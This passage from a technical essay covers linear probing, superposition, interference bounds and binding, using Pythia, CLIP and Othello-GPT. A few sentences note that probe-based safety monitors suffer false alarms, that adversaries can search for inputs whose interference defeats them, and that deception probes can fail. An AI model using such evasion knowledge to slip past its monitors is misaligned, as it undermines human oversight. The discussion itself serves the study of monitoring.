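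Looking at single neurons misleads most with the mixed code. For example, green might switch on neurons A and B, while the other three colours switch on A and C, B and C, and all three neurons, respectively. Neuron A then responds to three of the four colours and seems of little use. But the score A + B − C − 1.5 is positive only for green, so green has its own direction, which a probe finds by combining the three polysemantic neurons.

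The dense code gives each of the 16 objects one of the 16 on-off patterns of four neurons. A linear probe can pick out any one object, because each pattern is a corner of a four-dimensional cube and a hyperplane can separate any single corner from the rest. The four red objects occupy four corners, and only 88 of the 1,820 possible sets of four can be separated this way. If the network assigned the patterns at random, there would be about a 5% chance that any linear probe could detect "red". Here a probe's failure correctly indicates that the code has no separate "red" feature, although the four neurons together determine the colour of every object.

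A code without polysemantic neurons can also be ambiguous when two objects are in view. The compositional code, which has none, activates the same four neurons for a red circle with a blue square as for a blue circle with a red square.

### Probing a few neurons at a time

Gurnee and colleagues looked for such codes in seven Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes for more than 100 features and limited each probe to a fixed number of neurons, from 256 down to one.

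One experiment looked for neurons that detect 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security". The negative examples contained only one of the two words. Many single neurons were almost perfect on this test, but on a wider range of text they also fired for unrelated phrases. One of them, in the smallest model, responded to "prime factors" among many other things, but 16 of its 20 strongest activations in a large corpus came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at its strongest activations would have concluded that it detects German words.

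Summing the activations of three neurons in one layer separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. All three neurons were polysemantic but had little in common apart from this phrase, a pattern that looks like the mixed code.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the features were merely rotated relative to the neurons by comparing the best single neurons with the best axes after a random change of coordinates. The neurons did better, which would not happen if the features pointed in arbitrary directions. The other half of the case for superposition, that there are more features than neurons, rests on a counting argument. For example, GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million).

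A probe on three neurons can beat a probe on one even without superposition, so this result is weaker evidence of superposition than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player". A model could store this as three monosemantic neurons, for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". A probe would need all three to identify such players well.

Some neurons appeared monosemantic, mostly in the middle layers. One fired almost only on French text. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's prediction loss on French by 8%, but the same test in the largest model raised it by only 0.2%. The larger model may have other neurons with a similar function.

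### Newer measurements

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated this kind of probing on newer models with 113 classification tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and programming language. They measured AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.883 with one neuron, 0.908 with four and 0.925 with 16. They picked the best layer for each task by its test score, which slightly inflates all three averages.

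A probe on one neuron thus performs nearly as well as a larger probe on many tasks, and each added neuron helps less. A probe on the whole layer can use the same neurons and ignore the rest, so with enough training data it should do at least as well. Gurnee and colleagues found that for two-word phrases, the error fell steadily as they added neurons and then levelled off, which suggests that a full probe would do little better than a probe on the neurons added by that point.

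But a neuron can score well on a concept without representing it. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained probes for 1,500 two-word phrases on the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. Single neurons reached an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and sets of eight reached 0.98 to 0.99. They then checked the text that most strongly activated each phrase's best neuron, and it contained the phrase in 0.0% of cases. For features from a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to imitate an MLP layer's computation, the figure was 75.6%.

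In other respects their results favour neurons. In the later layers of the models they tested, transcoder features that closely match a single neuron often account for more than half of all feature activations. They also showed a language model some excerpts that activated one neuron and some that activated another, then asked it which neuron a new excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from each neuron's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. A neuron may therefore look monosemantic at its strongest activations but be polysemantic at weaker ones, which matters for a probe that has to set a threshold somewhere in between.

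For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 become active, none of them specific to red. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons do isolate red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself uses these combinations.

Counting shared neurons is less informative. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that the 30% of GPT-2's neurons most active for positive film reviews overlapped by more than 60% with those most active for negative ones, and interprets this as a high degree of polysemanticity. But two random sets of that size would already overlap by 30%, and both kinds of review are about films, so a monosemantic "film" neuron would count as shared.

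### Do shared neurons cause binding errors?

CLIP is a model that places images and captions in a common space, so that a picture lies close to its description. It often confuses which object has which property, a failure of *binding*. For example, it may match a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle with the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle". *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) proposes that a major cause is superposition in CLIP's image encoder, where features share neurons.

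They made 500 images, each with one to five simple objects, using five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 neurons, they took the 30 images that activated it most and calculated each of the 16 features' share of all the feature occurrences in those images. They kept the 1,000 most selective neurons, one of which responded most to circles, squares and the colour pink. For every pair of features, they then added the two features' shares in each neuron and summed over all the neurons. They used this total, S, to measure superposition. Pairs with a higher S tended to lie closer together in CLIP's output space, and images there were more often closer to the average for the wrong feature. They call the correlation weak and give no coefficient.

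S does not measure how much two features share neurons. If one neuron responds only to red and another only to squares, S for red and square is 1 + 1 = 2. If both neurons respond half to red and half to squares, S is still 2, because it adds red's total to square's total. The scores for all 120 pairs therefore come from 16 totals, one per feature, so the scatter plots contain much less independent evidence than they appear to.

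The error measure has a similar problem, because it records whether an image lies closer to the average for "red" or for "square", not whether CLIP encodes which object is red. The "neurons" are also outputs of the MLP's second matrix, with no nonlinearity after it, so even real sharing among them could be due to a rotation of the basis.

Better measures would still show only a correlation. Some features may be harder for CLIP to see, which could affect both their shares and their separation. To show that sharing causes binding errors, the researchers would have to change how much two features share neurons, keep the rest of the model the same, and see whether the errors change. They didn't intervene on the neurons, and they acknowledge that a more direct causal link is still needed, though they call superposition "a key bottleneck" in their conclusion.

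There is also a rival explanation with better evidence. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, confirmed that CLIP does little better than guessing at choosing between a correct caption and one with the properties swapped, with accuracies of 50% to 56% on three sets of images. They then trained full linear probes on the image embeddings alone to name the colour of a given object in a two-object scene. On one of the three sets, the probes were right 96% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing among the eight colours.

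The 12% is too low a baseline, since a probe that detects only which two colours are present can be right half the time. The researchers also trained an encoder to recognize the properties without linking them to objects, and probes on its image embeddings reached 66%. Probes on CLIP's reached 96%, and the 30-point gap is good evidence that CLIP's image embedding records which colour belongs to which object. The researchers also improved caption matching by applying a single linear transformation to the text embeddings, without changing the image encoder or its neurons.

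## Features stored linearly that no linear probe reads exactly

A full linear probe can weight the neurons in any way, so rotating the features doesn't make it less accurate. But in superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, no set of linear probes can recover the exact value of every feature, even if the activations follow the additive model h = Wf perfectly.

Such features are linearly represented, in Garg and colleagues' terms, but not all of them are linearly accessible with zero error. Lee and colleagues found that definitions of the "linear representation hypothesis" differ between papers, and they ask researchers who invoke the hypothesis to name the model, the location in the model, the feature and the evaluation data. The error measure belongs on that list too, because the same probe can look useless by one measure and nearly perfect by another.

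### What a probe can add up

Each neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the n features, with weights from one row of W. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these activations and adds a constant. Apart from the constant, its output is therefore also a weighted sum of the features, with weights that are a linear combination of the d rows of W. The set of all such combinations is the *row space* of W.

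Suppose we want a probe that returns a·f, where a is a list of n weights. Since w·h = (Wᵀw)·f, the probe is right for every f only if

a = Wᵀw,

which means that a lies in the row space. Reading feature 1 alone requires a = (1, 0, 0, …, 0), and counting the active features requires a = (1, 1, …, 1). The row space has at most d dimensions, whereas the possible lists a fill n dimensions, so when n exceeds d most of them are out of reach. Sparsity does not relax the condition. An input in which only feature j is active already forces the j-th entry of a to equal the probe's response to that feature, and n such inputs fix the whole list.

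When a lies outside the row space, a linear regression does best by using the nearest list inside it. If the features are independent and have equal variance, the share of feature i's variance that this explains (its R²) is the i-th diagonal entry of the projection onto the row space. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, call this number the feature's leverage. The n leverages add up to d if no row of W is redundant, so the average R² is exactly d/n, regardless of how the network arranges its directions or how rare the features are. That average is 40% for the pentagon and 0.4% for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

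An R² of 0.4% sounds like the end of linear probing. The smallest possible example shows why it isn't.

### Two features on one line

Shi and colleagues work through a code that stores two features in a single dimension, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. There are only four cases:

| Active | Probability | h | Best linear estimate of f₁ | ReLU(h) | Is h above 0.5? |
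|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | p | 0 | No |
| f₁ only | p(1 − p) | 1 | p + 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| f₂ only | p(1 − p) | −1 | p − 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Both | p² | 0 | p | 0 | No (wrong) |

Each feature has variance v = p(1 − p). The variance of h is 2v and its covariance with f₁ is v, so the best linear estimate of f₁ from h has slope v/(2v) = 0.5. The share of variance explained is v²/(v × 2v) = 0.5, regardless of p. This is the d/n rule with d = 1 and n = 2.

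The slope of 0.5 is a compromise between two equally common cases. A slope of 1 would be right when f₁ fires alone, but would give −1 instead of 0 when f₂ fires alone. A slope of 0.5 is off by about half in both cases. As the features become rarer, these errors become less frequent, but the variation in f₁ shrinks at the same rate, so R² stays the same.

A ReLU removes the negative readings, so it goes wrong only when both features fire. Its squared error is then 1, and

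R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. (With common features the ReLU loses its advantage. The two readouts tie at p = 1/3, and above that the linear one is better.)

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as being in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder can recover it with an R² of at least 1 − ε, and in *non-linear superposition* if only a non-linear decoder can. By this definition, f₁ and f₂ are in non-linear superposition when they are rare and ε is small. Shi and colleagues conclude that a feature can be present even if a linear probe scores low on it.

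That is correct for regression, but most probes are classifiers. The last column of the table shows a linear classifier with the score h − 0.5. It makes the same single mistake as the ReLU, with probability p², so at p = 0.01 it is right on 99.99% of inputs. Always answering "absent" would be right on 99%, so a fairer summary is that the probe finds 99% of the inputs where f₁ is present and has no false positives. The same direction in the same code explains half the variance in regression but classifies almost perfectly, so much of the apparent failure comes from using regression to answer a yes-or-no question.

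A threshold shows only that a feature is present, while the ReLU can also recover its value. If f₁ could be 0.3 or 0.9, ReLU(h) would return the right value whenever f₂ was off. Borobia and colleagues make the general point that when n exceeds d, no linear readout can reconstruct every value exactly, but a linear score with a threshold can still identify exactly which features are active if few enough are active at once.

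### Three features in a plane

How few is few enough depends on the directions. In the red, green and blue example, the directions are three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Any two overlap by −0.5, and all three add up to zero. The row space consists of the lists a whose entries add up to zero, so a linear probe can read the difference between two features exactly, but not any single feature, and it gets no information about the total of all three.

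If each feature is either 0 or 1, a threshold of 0.25 on the readings still labels all three features correctly in seven of the eight combinations. When only feature 1 is on, the readings along the three arrows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. When features 1 and 2 are on, they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. By symmetry, the threshold also works for the other combinations with one or two features on. It works when nothing is on because all the readings are then 0.

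The eighth, "all on", has an activation of zero, the same as "all off". No decoder can tell the two apart, whether it is a sparse autoencoder, a deep network or an exhaustive search, because it would receive the same input in both cases. If the features can take larger values, the error has no upper limit, because three features at 100 also cancel to zero.

Borobia and colleagues used the convex-hull test to calculate this breaking point for any set of directions. For each feature, a linear program finds the smallest number of active features at which the convex hull of activations with that feature present touches the hull of those without it. This number is 3 for the three arrows, so linear classification works with up to two active features. For the pentagon it is about 1.6, so no linear rule is reliable once two features can be active together.

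There is also a test for whether *any* decoder can recover the features from the activation. If two different inputs with at most k active features each share an activation, W sends their difference to zero, and that difference has at most 2k nonzero entries. So if W sends no nonzero list of this kind to zero, every input with at most k active features has its own activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues state this condition and a stricter one, the *restricted isometry property*, under which W roughly preserves the length of every list with at most 2k nonzero entries. The stricter condition also keeps the activations of different inputs well separated. For the three arrows, the nonzero list with the fewest nonzero entries that W sends to zero is (1, 1, 1), so the first condition guarantees only k = 1. If no value can be negative, inputs with two active features also have their own activations,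 because two different inputs can then share an activation only if one of them has all three features active.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, build half of this property into the linear representation hypothesis. Their version says that activations are sparse sums of directions and that W may not shrink any list with 2k nonzero entries below a fixed fraction of its length. Some decoder can then recover the features, but it need not be linear. They proved that if the inputs are varied enough, the only equally economical set of features is the true one, and predicted that sparse autoencoders of different sizes should find many of the same features. In two large text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger size they trained, up to 131,072 features. This is evidence for the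 sparse additive picture, but it doesn't establish how well linear probes can read those features.

### Quadratic and linear widths

Garg and colleagues asked how large d must be if a designer may choose both the directions and the probes. There are n features with values between −1 and 1, at most k of them nonzero, and the probes must read all n to within ε on every such input. They proved two bounds:

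- A width of order k² log n is enough, for fixed ε.
- A width of order (k²/log k) × log(n/k) is necessary, for fixed ε above √5 × k^1.5/√n.

The first proof constructs a direction for each feature by choosing every entry at random from +1/√d and −1/√d, and uses the same direction as the probe. The overlap between two such directions is an average of d random signs, and once d exceeds 4 ln n/μ², some choice of signs keeps every overlap below μ. Up to k active features then disturb a reading by at most kμ, so μ = ε/k is small enough. The bound on d grows as k² because ten times as many active features require overlaps a tenth the size, which take a hundred times as many dimensions. It grows only logarithmically with the number of features, so a layer can store exponentially many features and still give linear access to them if k stays small.

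The second bound is harder to prove because a probe need not point along its feature. Garg and colleagues give an extreme example. They start with nearly perpendicular directions, then add one long vector to every feature direction and a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to everything else, to every probe. If the added vectors have length 3, then after rescaling to length 1, any two features overlap by about 0.9, and each probe overlaps with its own feature by only about 0.1. Yet the probes' readings barely change, so the bound can't be proved by arguing that crowded feature directions must interfere.

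Their proof looks instead at the n × n matrix M, whose entry in row i and column j is the response of probe i to feature j. It goes as follows:

1. Because every response passes through d dimensions, M has rank at most d. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to read its own feature.
2. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere has a high rank. If d is too small, every group of n/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other by more than ε/k.
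3. If every group of that size contains such a pair, there must be a great many pairs overall. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, gives the number, and it follows that some probe responds this strongly to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. Switch on these k features and leave the probe's own feature off. The probe should read zero, but its reading is off by more than ε.

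Sparse optimization needs much less width. *Compressed sensing*, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that a width of order k log(n/k) is enough. The standard method, *basis pursuit*, finds the list f′ that satisfies Wf′ = h and has the smallest sum of absolute values. If the feature directions are suitable, as random ones almost always are, this returns every k-sparse f exactly. Whereas a linear probe scores each feature separately, basis pursuit fits all the features to h together, so the part of h it assigns to one feature no longer counts as evidence for another.

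Garg and colleagues showed that the quadratic lower bound also holds when features are 0 or 1 and each linear probe only has to classify its feature, using its own threshold. The proof is nearly the same, since k unwanted responses of more than 1/k are enough to make an absent feature score as high as a present one. Applying a ReLU or any other increasing function after the probe doesn't help either, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The ReLU did help in the two-feature code, but the criterion there was average squared error, and here the readout must be right on every input.

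### A million features with a hundred active

Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a model with a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. Nonlinear recovery would need about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical width of 4,096 lies between the two, so the activations would contain the concepts, but linear probes could not recover them.

The arithmetic is right, since 100 × ln(10,000) is 921 and (100²/ln 100) × ln(10,000) is 20,000. But both formulas hold only up to a constant factor, which the example sets to 1. The lower bound also has a condition on ε, and for these numbers it is

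ε > √5 × 100^1.5/√1,000,000 ≈ 2.24.

A feature lies between −1 and 1, so a probe that always outputs zero is never off by more than 1. That probe already meets a tolerance of 2.24, so the theorem implies nothing about the example. The classification version states only that k must be less than √n, but its proof also needs n to be larger than about 4k³, or 4 million, because it applies Alon's theorem to the same groups of features. The figures of 920 and 20,000 therefore illustrate how the two widths scale and should not be used as estimates.

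Still, a cruder argument shows that 4,096 dimensions are too few for perfect linear classification in this example. Suppose there are n features in d dimensions, and each probe is scaled so that its response to its own feature is 1. Borobia and colleagues use a standard inequality for matrices of rank d with ones on the diagonal: the squares of the other entries must add up to at least (n − d)/d per row, on average. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 243. For a probe to classify every input correctly, its 100 largest positive responses to other features must add up to less than 1, or it could score higher with its feature absent than with it present. Its 99 largest negative responses must also add up to less than 1 in size, or an input containing its feature could score below an empty one. Within these limits, the squares in a row can add up to at most about 103, so at least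 one probe must fail on at least one input. The same is true up to a width of about 9,600.

With 10 active features, the two formulas give 115 and 500 dimensions, both far below 4,096, and the condition on ε is a reasonable 0.07. But the constants matter here too. With ε = 0.5, the random construction is guaranteed to work only with at least 22,000 dimensions, and at 4,096 the guarantee covers just four active features. The cruder argument rules out perfect classification in 4,096 dimensions once 66 features are active. So somewhere between 4 and 66 active features, linear probes can no longer handle every combination of a million features.

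### Typical inputs

All of these results concern the worst input, where k unwanted responses push a reading the same way and add up to k times the size of one response. If the directions are random, some responses push up and others down, and the total is typically only √k times the size of one. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked out the exact distribution in *The Ball and the Box* for directions with random normal entries and features that are 0 or 1. Once the length of h is known, the readings of the absent features are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread of about √(k/d). Keeping that spread fixed takes a width d proportional to k instead of k².

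Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turned this into a guarantee with explicit constants. Fix which features are active, choose all directions at random, and read each feature along its own direction. If there is no noise, every reading is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ as soon as

d ≥ (2k/ε²) × ln(2n/δ).

For a million features, the different criteria give these widths:

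| What the decoder must achieve | Formula | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization: exact values on every input (constant dropped) | k ln(n/k) | 115 | 920 |
| Linear: values within ε on every input (lower bound, constant dropped) | (k²/ln k) ln(n/k) | 500 | 20,000, outside the theorem's range |
| Linear: values within 0.5 on every input (guaranteed) | 16k² ln n | 22,000 | 2.2 million |
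| Linear: values within 0.5 on a given input, with 99% probability (guaranteed) | 8k ln(200n) | 1,500 | 15,300 |
| Linear with the best threshold: all labels right on a typical input (approximate) | 2k(√ln k + √ln n)² | 550 | 6,900 |

The last row applies Li and colleagues' formula to reading single features. With 10 active features, 4,096 dimensions are more than enough by both typical-case criteria, but with 100 active they fall slightly short of both. The spread of the readings is then √(100/4,096) = 0.16, and an absent feature reads above 0.5 only 0.07% of the time. A single probe tested on equal numbers of positive and negative examples would therefore be 99.9% accurate, even though linear regression explains only 0.4% of the variance for the same code.

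That accuracy is less impressive when every feature has a probe. With a million absent features, an error rate of 0.07% produces almost 700 false alarms per input, when only 100 features are present. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the false alarms to about four, but the probes then miss about three of the 100 present features. A single monitor for a rare behaviour has the same problem over time, since it may run on a million harmless inputs for every few that matter.

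Errors can also come in bursts, because all probes read the same h. Li and colleagues considered probes for every pair of features and found that making the *expected* number of errors go to zero can take twice the width at which all outputs are usually right. The difference comes from a few inputs that produce very many errors.

A high-probability guarantee applies to each input separately, and among the enormous number of possible sets of 100 features, some will still produce interference that adds up instead of canceling. These sets hardly matter for describing ordinary text, but they matter more for a safety monitor, because someone who wants to evade it can search for them.

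The guarantee also assumes random directions, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative. Borobia and colleagues compared 40 sets of directions from released models, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from MLP layers, with equally many random directions of the same dimension. From the directions alone, they calculated a number of active features at which, for at least one feature, every linear classifier is certain to fail on some input. This number ranged from 13 to 45, and in all 40 cases it was lower than for random directions, by 4 to 40. The difference seems to come from what the models learned. A related test measures the total interference left by the best linear readout, and on that test sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized copy of one model were close to random directions in all ten layers. So real features probably interfere more than the formulas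 assume, although this too is a worst case and concerns only the most exposed feature in each set.

The biggest unknown is k, the number of features the model has active on each token. Sparse autoencoders don't measure k, because researchers choose how sparse to make them, often a few dozen active features per token. How accurately linear probes can read features at a width of 4,096 depends mostly on k.

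### Features that occur together

The formulas for typical inputs treat the active features as unrelated, but features such as "Christmas" and "December" tend to appear in the same texts. Correlation can make linear readout easier, because the row-space condition has to hold only for inputs that occur. For example, if two features are always on or off together and are stored as h = f₁ + f₂, then h/2 always returns f₁ correctly, even though the list (1, 0) is not in the row space. The second feature still contributes to the reading, but its contribution is now part of the correct value, which Prieto and colleagues call *constructive interference*. If the feature lists that occur span at most d dimensions, a linear readout can recover all n features exactly.

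To see how far real text allows this, they trained a small autoencoder on passages from Wikipedia. Each feature was 1 if the passage contained a particular word and 0 if not, for the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common function words. The network had to compress these features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. The representations of the months overlapped, but a decoder without a ReLU still recovered them with an R² of 0.98. The reconstruction of words related to the Beatles depended almost entirely on context. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages its R² exceeded 0.5, and the other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it.

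The benefit was uneven. In a network with 800 dimensions, using an R² of 0.5 as the cutoff, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and another 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. A linear classifier may still detect some of those 4,073 words, because these features are also 0 or 1. In the code h = f₁ − f₂, linear regression reached an R² of only 0.5, yet a linear classifier was almost perfect. A fair count of the words that linear probes miss would require applying a threshold to each linear score.

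A readout that relies on correlations is less reliable where those correlations don't hold. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July". A probe that detects Christmas partly through December loses that evidence in July, and it may respond to a December text that doesn't mention Christmas. On held-out text from the same source, such a probe can score higher than one that detects only the word "Christmas", but a test on new combinations of words could reverse the ranking.

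## Conjunctions, exclusive-or and binding

The calculations so far concern probes that read one feature. A probe for a combined concept depends on several features at once, so it collects interference from each of them. For some combinations, even perfect readings of the parts are not enough. Suppose that a network stores only component features, such as "red" and "circle", each along its own direction, and that there is no interference. Combined concepts then fall into three groups:

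| Group | Examples | Can one hyperplane read it? | Can any decoder read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes | "A and B", "A or B", "at least three of these five" | Yes | Yes |
| Other rules on the features | "exactly one of A and B", "A and B agree" | No | Yes |
| Bindings | "the circle is the red one", in a picture with several shapes | No | No |

Superposition matters most for the first group, where it can spoil a readout that would otherwise be perfect.

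### Adding up four readings

The obvious linear probe for the concept "all four warning signs are present" adds up the four feature directions and sets its threshold at 3.5, between the scores for three and four signs.

This margin is small even when the directions are orthogonal. The fourth sign raises the score by 1, but the summed weight vector has length √4 = 2, so the activations for three and four signs are 0.5 apart, measured perpendicular to the hyperplane. In general, the gap for a conjunction of m features is 1/√m, compared with 1 for a single feature.

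Superposition then adds interference to each reading. With random directions, its standard deviation is about √(k/d), as it was for single features. If d is 1,024 and 64 other features are active, each with value 1, the standard deviation is about √(64/1,024) = 0.25.

The following is an illustration, not a measurement of any model. It assumes that the interference is roughly Gaussian and independent across the four readings, and that the probe reads along the feature directions. It ignores overlaps among the four signs.

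A probe for one sign has its threshold at 0.5, which is two standard deviations from both 0 and 1, so it errs about 2.3% of the time. A probe for all four signs adds four readings, which doubles the standard deviation to 0.5. Its threshold of 3.5 is only one standard deviation from both 3 and 4, so it errs in about 16% of cases where three or four signs are present.

The alternative is to apply a threshold to each reading first and then check that all four passed. This misses about 9% of true cases, because any of the four readings can fall short. It wrongly accepts about 2% of inputs with three signs, because the one absent sign has to read above 0.5. The same calculation for other numbers of parts gives:

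| Parts | Summed readout: errors on the closest cases | Thresholds first: true cases missed | Thresholds first: inputs lacking one part accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 16% | 8.8% | 2.1% |
| 8 | 24% | 17% | 1.9% |

Thresholding first works better because it removes most of the interference before it can accumulate. In the summed readout, three signs that each read 1.2 total 3.6, which makes up for a missing fourth. But thresholding first takes two steps, so it is a small nonlinear network rather than a linear probe.

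Training the linear probe would not help much here. If interference is equally strong in every direction, the plain sum is already the best linear readout. If some interfering features are much more common than others, a trained probe can give less weight to their directions. More width does help. The variance of the summed interference is mk/d, so a conjunction of m features needs m times the width to match the error rate of a single feature. At d = 4,096, the error rate of the summed readout for four signs returns to 2.3%, while thresholding each sign first misses only about one true case in 8,000.

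All of this is easy to miss if the negative examples in the test set are ordinary texts with none of the four signs. The probe then only has to tell a score of 0 from a score of 4, and with a threshold of 2 it is right 99.997% of the time. But the same probe accepts 98% of texts with three signs and half of those with two. A developer who wants to know whether a probe detects the conjunction has to test it on texts that lack just one part.

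### Black, white, mine and theirs

By the earlier parallelogram argument, no hyperplane can separate the true and false cases of exclusive-or, even without interference. The best-known example in a trained network is Othello-GPT, which researchers at first misinterpreted.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer with d = 512 to continue games, using 20 million random legal games written as lists of squares. The network never saw a board or the rules, but its top choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. When they removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, the rate of illegal moves was still 0.02%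 on games that included the missing ones, so the network was not relying on memorized games.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of 20% to 23% at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. They concluded that if the network represented the board, "it does not have a simple linear form".

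Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but labelled the discs "mine" and "theirs", as seen by the player about to move. These are the error rates at the best layer in each study:

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
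| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | Not tried | 0.4% |

With the right labels, a linear probe did better than the nonlinear probe had done with the wrong ones.

The linear probes' error rate of 20% to 25% shows that they had learned very little about colour. About 53% of the squares in the data of Li and colleagues were empty, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would have an error rate of 23.5%. Empty squares are easy to recognize, since a square is occupied as soon as someone plays there. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the network's first attention step.

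This is expected, because a disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A hyperplane can get 75% of exclusive-or cases right, which would give a total error of about 12%. But standard probe training minimizes cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes. When the four exclusive-or cases are equally common, the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives every input the same score, so it does no better than chance.

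Exclusive-or is symmetric, so any two of "black", "mine" and "black to move" determine the third. If the network had stored "black" and "black to move", the linear probe for "mine" would have failed instead. A failure of this kind may mean only that the network stores the other two features. Nanda argues in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Othello-GPT represents "this cell has my colour" because it predicts moves for both players. The rule for flipping discs is the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "theirs". Some of the network's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

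The network uses these directions to choose its moves. Nanda and colleagues added a "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations to flip one disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' earlier method, which used a nonlinear probe and several steps of optimization, averaged 0.12. The nonlinear probe had therefore also found a representation that the network uses, but described it in a more complicated way.

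Two further checks support the linear reading. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well one can predict the board from a record of who placed each disc, ignoring flips. With the labels black, white and empty, this method reached 80% accuracy and the linear probe 74%. With the labels mine, theirs and empty, the method reached 81% and the linear probe 99%, so the activations must also reflect the flips. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a search for a second copy of the board. A linear probe at layer 5 had 99.4% accuracy. After the researchers deleted its directions from the activations and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, the level of a random guess among three labels. This rules out a second linear copy, but not a nonlinear one.

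The failed probe badly understated what the network represented, and probing for a better concept fixed the problem. The nonlinear probe correctly showed that the network represented the board, but it could have worked out black and white from "mine" and the turn, so its success did not reveal which concepts the network had stored. Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of labels as an example of "projecting our preconceptions". They add that whether a representation is linear can depend on the concept. If a neuron's activation were the square of the distance between two objects, it would represent distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly.

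This fix is harder to apply outside Othello. The researchers knew all of the game's rules, and a nonlinear probe had shown that the information was present in the model. A developer whose linear probe for deception fails has no such rules from which to derive a better concept.

### When the parts add up to the same thing

In the Othello case, the activation does determine the colour of each disc, and the linear probe is too simple to read it. With binding, the information may be missing altogether. A variant of an example from Olah shows how the two problems are related. Suppose that a network stores colours and shapes along separate directions, and that we want a probe that accepts red circles and blue squares but rejects blue circles and red squares. Adding up the activations for the two accepted objects gives the same total as adding up those for the two rejected ones:

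(red + circle) + (blue + square) = (blue + circle) + (red + square)

If each picture contains one object, the equation means that the two pairs of activations have the same midpoint. No hyperplane can separate the pairs, but a nonlinear decoder can, because the four activations are different. If a picture instead contains both a red circle and a blue square, and the network adds up their features, the left side of the equation is the activation for that picture. The right side is the activation for a picture of a blue circle and a red square. The two activations are identical, so no decoder can tell the pictures apart.

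The equation holds even if all four directions are perpendicular, so superposition does not cause the problem and adding dimensions does not fix it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara, which has the same sum of parts as a capybara perched on a duck. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 also have the same parts.

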